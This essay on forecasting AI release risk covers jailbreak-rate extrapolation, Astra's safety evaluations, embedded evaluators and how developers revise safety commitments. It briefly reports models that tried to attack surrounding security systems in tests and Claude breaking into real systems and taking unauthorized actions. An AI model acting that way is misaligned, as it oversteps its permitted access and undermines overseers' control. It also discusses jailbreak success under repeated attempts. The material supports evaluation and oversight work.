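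Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests. The riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities above 1 in 10,000, and the riskiest 0.1% above 1 in 1,000. In base-10 logarithms, the left-hand side of the formula falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, when n grows tenfold. It should fall by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase, to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. These values mean that the riskiest request in 10,000 should succeed about 0.6% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 2%. Trying each of the 1,000 test requests once would most likely have produced no failures.

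The researchers tested this on requests for instructions on how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, though many of the probabilities were so small that an error of this size would make no practical difference. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. In a smaller and more realistic test, which counted any reply containing a key piece of the instructions, the forecasts were off by 17 percentage points on average.

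The method assumes that requests in the test and after release come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because a model wrote all the requests for each substance from the same instruction. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distribution shifts, and they note that real attackers adapt to the model. Their simulated releases were also at most a thousand times larger than the tests. The method therefore suits a developer going from 10,000 sessions to a million with similar customers. If the model is opened to the public at the same time, or somebody publishes a jailbreak, the developer needs a new sample of requests before extrapolating.

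### What Astra's results say about the released product

OpenAI's results for Astra, published two days before the launch, came from several configurations of the model. The table shows three of them, from *Path to Astra*.

| Result | What OpenAI tested | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | A set of jailbreak tests about hacking | Astra resists these attacks much better than its predecessor | How often attackers succeed against the whole product |
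| Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks | The model with Daybreak Blue access, which is for defenders | Approved defenders can get a very capable tool | What an ordinary subscriber can get it to do |
| Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems, while Sol tried in 56% of tests | A simulated environment in which safeguards did not intervene | The model itself improved on this kind of task | How it behaves in other situations |

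The first figure, 8.5%, shouldn't be read as the share of harmful requests that succeed in ChatGPT. Most people asking for help with a crime don't use a jailbreak, and the product has further safeguards, including classifiers that look for abuse and stricter limits for accounts that OpenAI considers risky. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated ones might get the account blocked, so the 59% is only illustrative, but the chance of stopping a determined person could still be lower than 91.5%. A reader can more safely rely on the drop in the share of requests that got through, from 41% to 8.5%.

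The refusal result also had a short life for some users, since OpenAI planned to loosen the launch restrictions for defenders within weeks. Anyone assessing the defenders' version needs to measure refusals again. The ExploitBench score raises the opposite problem. It came from a version with fewer restrictions than most customers get, so it is good evidence about the danger if safeguards fail or someone steals the weights, and poor evidence about everyday use. (OpenAI also suspected that Astra might have seen the test's answers in training. It built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra did much better than Sol on that too.)

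Readers need the number of tests to interpret the third result. Finding no attempts in 30 tests is compatible with a true rate of up to almost 10%, compared with about 0.1% if there were none in 3,000.

### What an evaluation report should contain

An evaluator can save readers most of this work. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final version, a "railfree" version, and access to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has a change log at the top, where readers can check for later revisions. Such documents could add a statement of when each finding stops applying. For the invented May test, the statement might look like this.

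| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version tested | The weights of 12 May, identified by a digital fingerprint, with safeguards on and off |
| Conditions | Command line but no web browser, ten hours per task, attackers hired by the evaluator |
| Plan assumed | Release to all subscribers on 1 June, as announced on 3 March |
| Finding 1 | With safeguards off, the model can break into the test network. Void if the weights change. |
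| Finding 2 | Attackers got past the safeguards in 5 of 200 attempts. Void if the weights or safeguards change, or if anyone publishes a jailbreak that works. |
| Finding 3 | The model could not attack a power company's control system. Void if the weights change, or if users get more tools or more time per task. |
| Expiry date | 12 August for findings 2 and 3. Finding 1 has none. |

The deployment plan belongs in the test report because it shaped the choice of tests. An evaluator who expects millions of subscribers will spend most of the budget on common jailbreaks. If only a few hundred vetted organisations will have access, it would make more sense to test what happens when an employee misuses the model or a criminal steals a password.

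An expiry date covers changes that nobody reports or notices. Three months is a judgement, based partly on METR's estimate that the length of task AI can handle doubles in only slightly more time than that. By August, attackers will therefore probably have better AI tools to combine with the model, and the May finding that it could not do this will be less reassuring. The finding may still be true after it expires, but it shouldn't count towards a decision until someone has checked it.

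### Telling outside assessors about changes

Voiding conditions are useful only if the evaluator learns that one has occurred. Evaluators who test a model once, shortly before release, usually won't. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It also says that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

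In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot along these lines with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo planned to send six people for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using versions of the model saved during the run and records from the company's monitors. This should show METR how the model changed during training, but not how OpenAI changes the product afterwards.

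Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Its staff get six weeks from early December. They can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The account doesn't mention any duty for OpenAI to tell assessors when a model, a safeguard or a release plan changes. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI had cancelled a model like GPT-6.1 while Transluce was assessing it, the public might never have seen the findings, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would have received them in full.

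Critics mostly objected to how little the assessors could see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). An assessor would probably first hear through employees or Slack that a team had replaced a monitor or moved a launch date. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this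 kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

By early December, the plan for the pilot itself seemed to have changed. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's Mark Chen said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give, and that discussions were continuing. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI narrowed the scope or the two sides had understood it differently from the start. A dated list of the models, training stages and systems in scope would have settled that.

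A short notification clause would fix much of the problem without giving evaluators broad access to the company. The developer would agree to report any event on the evaluator's list of conditions that void earlier results. It would do so before the changed version reaches users, or within a day if the change was an emergency. The developer would also identify the old and new versions so that the evaluator could tell which findings to withdraw and which to retest.

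The evaluator also needs the right to say publicly and immediately that a finding no longer applies. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before it appeared, and a notice that waits for approval could come too late to inform the decision it was meant for. The parties could agree in advance on a single sentence that discloses nothing else, such as "Finding 2 no longer applies to the version on sale".

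*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. This is reasonable, since publishing a flaw in a safeguard before it is fixed helps attackers. But by the time the report appears, the finding will describe a version that no longer exists. The evaluator should therefore repeat the test after the fix and publish both results, with the date and version for each.

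## Writing and assessing staged release commitments

A staged release commitment is a developer's published promise about what must be true before the next stage, or about what it will do if a test goes badly. A developer can write careful rules for its stage gates and promise to tell evaluators about every new version, then withdraw both when they become inconvenient. Before relying on a commitment, a forecaster has to judge how likely the developer is to keep it, which depends a good deal on the wording.

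### The parts of a commitment

A commitment that outsiders can check has seven parts. The table applies them to a goal from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets. In February 2026, the company aimed to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal and its outcome.

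| Part | What it settles | Anthropic's jailbreak goal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What brings the promise into force | None, since the goal applied from the start |
| Measurement | How anyone will know whether the developer has met the condition | A report comparing the company's finds with the bounty's |
| Required action | What the developer has to do | Build an internal method that matches or beats the bounty |
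| Deadline | By when | 1 January 2027 |
| Decision-maker | Who rules on the result | Anthropic |
| Evidence published | What outsiders get to see | An account of the comparison |
| Change procedure | How the developer may alter the other six parts | Anthropic may change the goal, and archives the old version |

Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. The measurement is the weakest part, because the company itself judged whether its finds were "more substantial in aggregate". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company will also publish a policy framework on the speed of AI development by 15 January 2027. That promise has an exact date but even less to measure, because almost any document on the subject would fulfil it.

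For a forecaster, the change procedure matters most because a developer can use it to replace any other part of the commitment. Someone who correctly predicts the test result, the measurement and the managers' reaction will still be wrong if the rule has changed by the time the result arrives. The procedure also determines how much warning outsiders get. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for catastrophic risks, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic has to publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so it could announce a weaker rule and act on it the same day.

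### Anthropic's policy from version 2 to version 3.4

Under version 2, Anthropic promised to pause training and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The first version, from 2023, allowed an exception to this promise only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. Version 2 widened the exception to cover any rival that passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, while admitting the danger and pressing the US government to act. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle.

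Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. It separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse went into the first group, and security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model went into the second. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did not match them, but now starts from weaker ones, which it strengthens if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

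Two new kinds of document, the Roadmap and the Risk Report, partly fill the gap. Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it went ahead. It also has to report any noteworthy departure from the safeguards it described, generally in the next Risk Report. A forecaster should treat these as promises to explain decisions, which are easier to keep than promises to stop.

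Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, still requires delays in two situations. Both concern a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. One careless rival close behind is enough to rule out both, so a forecaster should put a low probability on a delay that the policy requires. (Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause when nothing requires it to.)

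The research threshold itself has a complicated history, which the table pieces together from the policy's changelog, Anthropic (2026), GovAI and later documents.

| Date | What happened to the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Version 2.0 introduces it |
| March 2025 | Version 2.1 splits it into two levels, the lower being a model that can do an entry-level researcher's job |
| 10 February 2026 | Anthropic decides that Claude Opus 4.6 is below the lower level, but finds this increasingly hard to be sure of |
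| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 drops the lower level and keeps the higher, two years of AI progress in one |
| 2 April 2026 | Version 3.1 specifies progress in AI capabilities overall, as opposed to researchers' productivity |
| 8 July 2026 | Version 3.4 excludes the case in which AI tools merely keep progress from slowing |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic announces that it has met the threshold |

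Suppose someone had asked in January 2026 whether Anthropic would declare the lower level crossed by June. Two weeks after the company wrote that it was struggling to rule this out, a rewrite removed the level and the duty attached to it, which was to make a case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. The timing looks bad, though the official who led the rewrite says he had been pushing for it for about a year.

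The November announcement was also hard to interpret. It appeared in a securities filing the day after the technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the two documents. In the report, Anthropic was uncertain but did not think the model had met the threshold. In the filing, it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Zinner notes that both can be true, but a question about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold by 10 November could resolve yes or no depending on which document counted.

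Outside evaluators might have declared the threshold crossed earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Readers can't easily check who was right. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and list what was missing.

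### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI makes these judgements itself, but forecasters can watch for the announcement.

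OpenAI did not need this clause to release Astra, because it relied on its own new safeguards. The framework's other provisions mattered more. OpenAI had said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August it stopped the Astra work that fell short of a tougher security standard and let the rest continue. Because "development" is such a broad term, it is unclear whether this met the commitment. The partial stop may have been less than the promised halt, or OpenAI may already have specified the controls, in which case the halt no longer applied.

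On 18 August, 12 days after OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical, it told reporters that it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios, OpenAI said this was because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that it had only imagined when it wrote most of the document in 2023. The rewrite may well have been overdue, but it came just as the text began to matter, and a forecaster who had relied on the old version for a prediction about the autumn had to allow for a new one.

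Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels". Before general release of a model that reaches one, it calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The third version, published that September, added a level for harmful manipulation and extended safety-case reviews to some large internal deployments. The caveat about other organisations is as broad as Anthropic's and has fewer conditions than OpenAI's, so it is little help in predicting what Google DeepMind would do if a competitor released a model without similar measures.

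### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. They must review the framework at least once a year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

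The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to record how and why they changed a framework, with a version number and a date, and give the EU's AI Office the updated text within five business days. They also have to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing ones, and may give this estimate as a probability distribution. Where these estimates are public, forecasters can use them directly.

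Neither set of rules prevents a developer from weakening its framework. The hypothetical developer could change its rule on 20 May, release the model on 1 June, and have until 19 June to explain the change to Californians. SB 53 requires developers to comply with whichever version of their framework is in force, so a developer about to break a promise has a reason to amend it first. A forecaster should therefore expect the law to make open breaches rarer and amendments somewhat more common.

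Forecasters should also check which document the law covers. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. A change to the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore not require a legal justification.

### Why developers break promises they meant to keep

Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, which means that the best plan to announce today will no longer be the best one to carry out when the time comes. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a flood plain. A government does best to announce that it will never build flood defences there, so that nobody builds houses. But if houses are built, its best choice is then to protect them, and people who foresee this build anyway.

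Some made-up numbers show how this works for a release. Suppose that a promise to hold back after a bad test is worth $30 million to a developer, because it makes hiring easier and regulators friendlier. There is a 25% chance of a bad test. Holding back would then cost $80 million, and breaking the promise would cost $50 million in lost trust. A developer that makes the promise and keeps it can expect to gain

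30 − 0.25 × 80 = $10 million,

so the promise is worth making. But after a bad test, breaking it is $30 million cheaper than keeping it. A developer that breaks its promise after everyone has trusted it gains even more on average:

30 − 0.25 × 50 = $17.5 million.

If outsiders expect this, the promise is worth almost nothing from the start, and the developer misses out on the $10 million it could have gained by being believable.

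One solution is to raise the cost of breaking the promise by more than $30 million, for example through contracts that entitle customers to refunds. But a developer that also decides whether the test went badly could avoid that cost by concluding that the result fell just short of the threshold.

A developer may change its policy because it has learned that a test was useless or that a safeguard protects against the wrong danger, and such a change is not time inconsistency. A reasonable way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the developer would have written the exception into the original promise if it had thought of it, and whether people would have trusted the promise as much with the exception in it.

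### The case for flexible goals

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, Karnofsky (2026) argues that the old commitments were distorting Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher capability thresholds, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could do the company great damage, with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the capabilities in question. He does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

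His second argument is that nobody can choose the right promises years ahead. Anthropic worked hard to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes a model harder to steal. Karnofsky still considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew effort away from many duller security improvements. There was a smaller example in the company's first year under the policy. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late because its teams were improving the tests. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying the shorter one had led to rushed work.

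Thresholds also proved less clear than their designers had hoped. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards because it could no longer show that its models posed little risk of helping novices make biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0, added that laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused in such a situation would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

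In his experience, public goals work when they are ambitious but achievable. He believes the old policy made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak for certain dangerous uses because it gave many busy teams a shared target that their leaders supported. He compares setting such goals to running a 5K, where aiming for a personal best leads to a faster time than aiming for the world record.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to agree with most of it. They think openly dropping the promise was better than keeping it, because keeping it would have meant either pausing and falling behind or using the exception, which would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk. They still wanted more unconditional commitments, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals.

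### The case for firm commitments

Critics reply that people had already acted on the promise. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects examples of what employees had told them. Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic of the company, recalls more than a dozen times when staff described the policy as binding Anthropic to a mast, like Ulysses. When someone complained online that it was unclear when the company would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear". People relied partly on such assurances when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or how much to support it. The policy's text allowed for revisions, but employees often dismissed people who expected this kind of revision.

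Mowshowitz and Habryka object that a developer which benefits from a promise and then withdraws it has to face some consequence, or promises will be worthless to everyone. In terms of the numbers above, Anthropic took the $17.5 million. Mowshowitz doesn't argue that Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would, and he gives it credit for admitting the change early. Habryka even considers the old policy unworkable. Mowshowitz also thinks that the new policy provides a permanent excuse, since some rival will always be behaving worse.

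A firm promise has another advantage over flexible goals. Williams and Freund accept that a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act. A Risk Report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and goes ahead anyway would not have the same effect.

### What the 2026 record shows

In November, less than nine months after it stopped attaching a pause to the higher levels, Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold. This is what we would expect if Karnofsky's argument is right, but it could also be explained by the company's preparations to sell shares to the public. Misleading statements to investors are punishable under securities law, so Anthropic had a strong reason to be frank regardless of version 3.0.

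Anthropic also held back several times when its policy didn't require it to. It restricted the April release, and it paused some training after its models broke into real systems during tests. Teams had to meet security conditions before returning to their old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). If that pause counts as pulling back, OpenAI and Anthropic pulled back after seven of the nine bad results, not six. Some decisions to carry on may have gone unreported, so two in three is still a reasonable estimate.

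At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described further voluntary steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". Reports of one step, a six-week delay, differ. Johnson says that Anthropic delayed a release. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. If so, the model's release was probably still some way off. Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of other new models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. A forecaster who read only one of these articles could easily mistake which event was delayed by six weeks.

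These delays suggest that a company can act cautiously without a firm promise. But they also support the critics, because outsiders could not have predicted the delays from the policy and cannot say exactly what will end them. Amodei said the company might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", but he gave no standard for being satisfied.

OpenAI's slowdown is the best evidence for written thresholds. The company had defined the Critical level long before Astra, and it slowed down when it could not rule that level out. It might have done the same without a framework, but the definition made it harder to say nothing. Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's pause lasted a few weeks, and it is debatable whether that is significant, but it was more than many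 critics of voluntary commitments expected.

Mowshowitz also made a prediction, and promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. Anthropic's six-week delay is not very long, and the company's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But one day's share price is poor evidence of cost, and Amodei called the company's delays costly. In October, before this delay, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company had done things he greatly appreciated, some at substantial cost, and others that deeply disappointed him.

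Judging by this record, developers will accept delays of a few weeks whether or not they have promised to. Nobody has yet tested whether any of them would accept a delay of six months, so a forecaster predicting how they would respond to one should give little weight to either the old commitments or the recent good behaviour.

### Forecasting whether a developer will keep its word

Suppose a developer has promised to withhold its next model from the public if the model crosses a written threshold for hacking ability. A forecaster wants to know how likely the developer is to withhold the model under this promise within six months. It helps to estimate the probabilities of three events in order, each time assuming that the earlier events have happened.

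| What has to happen | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer declares that the model has crossed the threshold | 0.6 | Trends in test results, evaluators' views, the developer's own forecasts and legal filings |
| The promise is still the same by then | 0.7 | How often the developer has changed that clause, announced rewrites, the notice period |
| The developer does what it promised | 0.8 | Past lapses, the cost of acting, whether anyone can enforce the promise |

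The chance that all three hold is

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336,

or about 34%. Each number looks fairly reassuring alone, so people who think about them one at a time tend to overestimate the total.

For the second probability, a developer's revision history gives a starting point. Anthropic changed its policy eight times in the 34 months from September 2023 to July 2026. Two of these changes, versions 2.0 and 3.0, were broad rewrites. If rewrites arrive at a constant average rate, the chance of getting through six months without one is

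e^(−2 × 6 / 34) ≈ 0.70.

The same formula gives about a 24% chance of no revision of any kind. Forecasters should use the specific clause's history where possible. Anthropic changed its research threshold four times in the 21 months after introducing it, which gives that clause a 32% chance of going six months without a change. These figures are rough because the counts are small and five of the eight revisions came in less than five months of 2026.

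A constant rate is also too optimistic if developers revise a rule because it is about to apply. OpenAI announced its rewrite within two weeks of Astra's test results. If the chance that the promise survives falls from 0.7 to 0.5 once the developer declares the threshold crossed, the total falls from 34% to 24%.

The three probabilities also show what both sides of the dispute stand to lose. Suppose stiff penalties raise the last probability from 0.8 to 0.95, but make the developer so reluctant to declare the threshold crossed that the first falls from 0.6 to 0.45. The total is then

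0.45 × 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 0.30,

which is worse than before, as Karnofsky would expect. If an independent evaluator makes the declaration instead, with a probability of 0.7, the total rises to 47%. Penalties and an outside decision on the trigger therefore work much better together than penalties alone.

So far the calculation covers only a promise that the developer carries out as written. The developer may also hold the model back for other reasons. Say that it would do so 30% of the time after weakening the promise, and 10% of the time if it never declared the threshold crossed. This adds

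0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.094,

so the chance that it holds the model back for any reason is about 43%. An insurer would want the 43%, while somebody deciding how far to trust the developer's next promise would want the 34%. Anthropic's delays in 2026 belong almost entirely to the difference between them.

### Making a vague commitment checkable

The wording of Anthropic's pause on general releases is a good candidate for rewriting. According to Amodei, the pause will last until the company improves its misuse classifiers, which "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Outsiders don't know what the standard is, who decides when the classifiers meet it, or what evidence the company will publish. A checkable version, with invented numbers, might read as follows:

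> We will not open a new frontier model to the public until its misuse classifiers pass an outside test. An evaluator named on our website will make 400 attempts to get prohibited help from the version we intend to release. The classifiers pass if no more than 12 attempts succeed. The evaluator decides whether they have passed and publishes the count within seven days, whatever the result. After a failure, only vetted organisations may use the model. We may improve the classifiers and repeat the test, with new attacks, at most twice. If the model has not passed within 120 days of the first test, we will cancel its public release. We may make this commitment stricter at any time. We will publish any other change, with our reasons, at least 60 days before it takes effect, and it will not apply to a model whose testing has begun. If the attacks leak or the test stops working, the evaluator may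 replace the test with one that it certifies as at least as hard. These rules for changing the commitment also apply to changes to the rules themselves.

The first paragraph covers six of the seven parts. The limit on repeat tests matters because classifiers that let through 5% of attacks have a 3.6% chance of passing a single test and about a 10% chance of passing at least one of three.

The second paragraph allows the changes that Karnofsky wants to protect. The developer can add safeguards at once, and the evaluator can replace a test that no longer works. The developer can even abandon the whole commitment because a rival has released something worse, as long as it waits 60 days and keeps the old rule for any model already in testing. Those conditions prevent the developer from calling the standard unreasonable to excuse a model that has just failed it.

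Without the last sentence, the developer could delete the notice period first and then change everything else the same day. It could still ignore that sentence. To make ignoring it expensive, the developer could put the commitment into its contracts with large customers and let them leave without penalty if it releases a model that failed. A forecaster could then use the contract terms to estimate what a breach would cost, and compare that with what the developer would lose by waiting.

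## Publishing and scoring forecasts that developers may act on

A worrying forecast may lead a developer to restrict its release, and the forecast will then look too high. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank thinks a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default even more likely. A warning to an AI developer is more likely to help prevent the outcome it predicts. Sometimes prevention is the purpose of predicting. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that doctors predict disease partly so that they can prevent it.

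### A forecast that changes its own answer

Suppose the invented developer takes more care the higher the published forecast is. If the forecaster publishes a probability p, the chance of a serious incident becomes

0.30 − 0.5p.

Publishing a forecast of 30% lowers the chance of an incident to 15%, and publishing 10% leaves it at 25%. Only a forecast of 20% still matches the chance after the developer reacts. Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction performatively stable, meaning that it is the best prediction for the world that results from using it.

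A forecaster could try to find the stable value by repeated correction. After a forecast of 30% leads to a 15% chance of an incident, the next forecasts would be 15%, 22.5% and 18.75%, approaching 20%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges if predictions don't affect outcomes too strongly and some technical conditions hold. But each AI release either has an incident or doesn't, so the forecaster can't observe the 15% and has to estimate the developer's reaction instead.

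The stable forecast does not get the best score. The scores in the table are squared errors, with an incident counted as 1 and no incident as 0, so lower is better.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of an incident | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 0.210 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.160 |
| 27.5% | 16.25% | 0.149 |
| 30% | 15% | 0.150 |
| 60% | 0% | 0.360 |

A forecaster who cares only about the score will publish 27.5%, although the true chance of an incident will then be about 16%. Exaggerating the risk makes incidents rarer, and rare events are easier to predict. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that every scoring rule that normally rewards honesty has cases like this. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

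The most accurate forecast isn't necessarily the most useful either. In this example, publishing 60% would prevent every incident, though developers would presumably stop reacting once they noticed the exaggeration. Acting on a forecast can also cause harm while making the forecast more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients it expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they don't get radiotherapy, even though they would benefit most from it. They die sooner as a result, and the model then separates long from short survivors even better than before. A forecast that small hospitals will make little use of early access to an AI model could do similar damage if it leads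 the developer to deny them access, which would make the forecast come true.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also show, for a simple case, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed nothing. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time.) The stable 20% forecast is consistent with this, because it lowers the chance of an incident from 30% and would have looked too low before anyone reacted to it.

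### When no single number is right

Developers may also react abruptly. Suppose the test has flagged the model, and the developer will restrict the release if the published risk is above 10% and release to everyone otherwise. In the earlier tree, the risk after a flag was 4.3% for a restricted release and 20.3% for a broad one. Any published forecast will therefore be wrong, because a forecast above 10% leads to a true risk of 4.3% and a forecast of 10% or less leads to 20.3%.

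The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reasons like this make accurate economic forecasts generally impossible, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that self-consistent forecasts can exist even though people react to them. Perdomo shows that forecasters can find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even when people react abruptly, by sometimes choosing at random between two almost identical numbers. In the example, the forecaster could publish 10% about 36% of the time and 10.1% otherwise. Incidents would then follow 10% of the forecasts, as predicted, but the forecaster would in effect be choosing at random which flagged models reach the public. Perdomo makes the same criticism of such forecasts in general, arguing that they can always be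 achieved but are often undesirable.

Some questions have more than one correct forecast because publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose readers withdraw their money if it predicts a bank run. Under the reactions they assume, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct. Something similar could happen if a forecast that one developer will release early makes its rivals hurry, which then makes the first developer hurry too.

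Forecasters should usually give a separate forecast for each possible response by the developer. A forecast of "4.3% if restricted, 20.3% if broad" is right whichever the developer chooses. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove that this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response and no hidden factor influences both the response and the outcome. The first condition would fail if the 20.3% forecast led criminals to hurry to get access or companies to fix their software.

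### Whom to tell

| Option | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Publish one number | Everyone can use it and check it later | Readers can't tell whether it already allows for the developer's reaction |
| Tell only the developer | Attackers learn nothing | Outsiders can't use it or check it, and it may still change the outcome |
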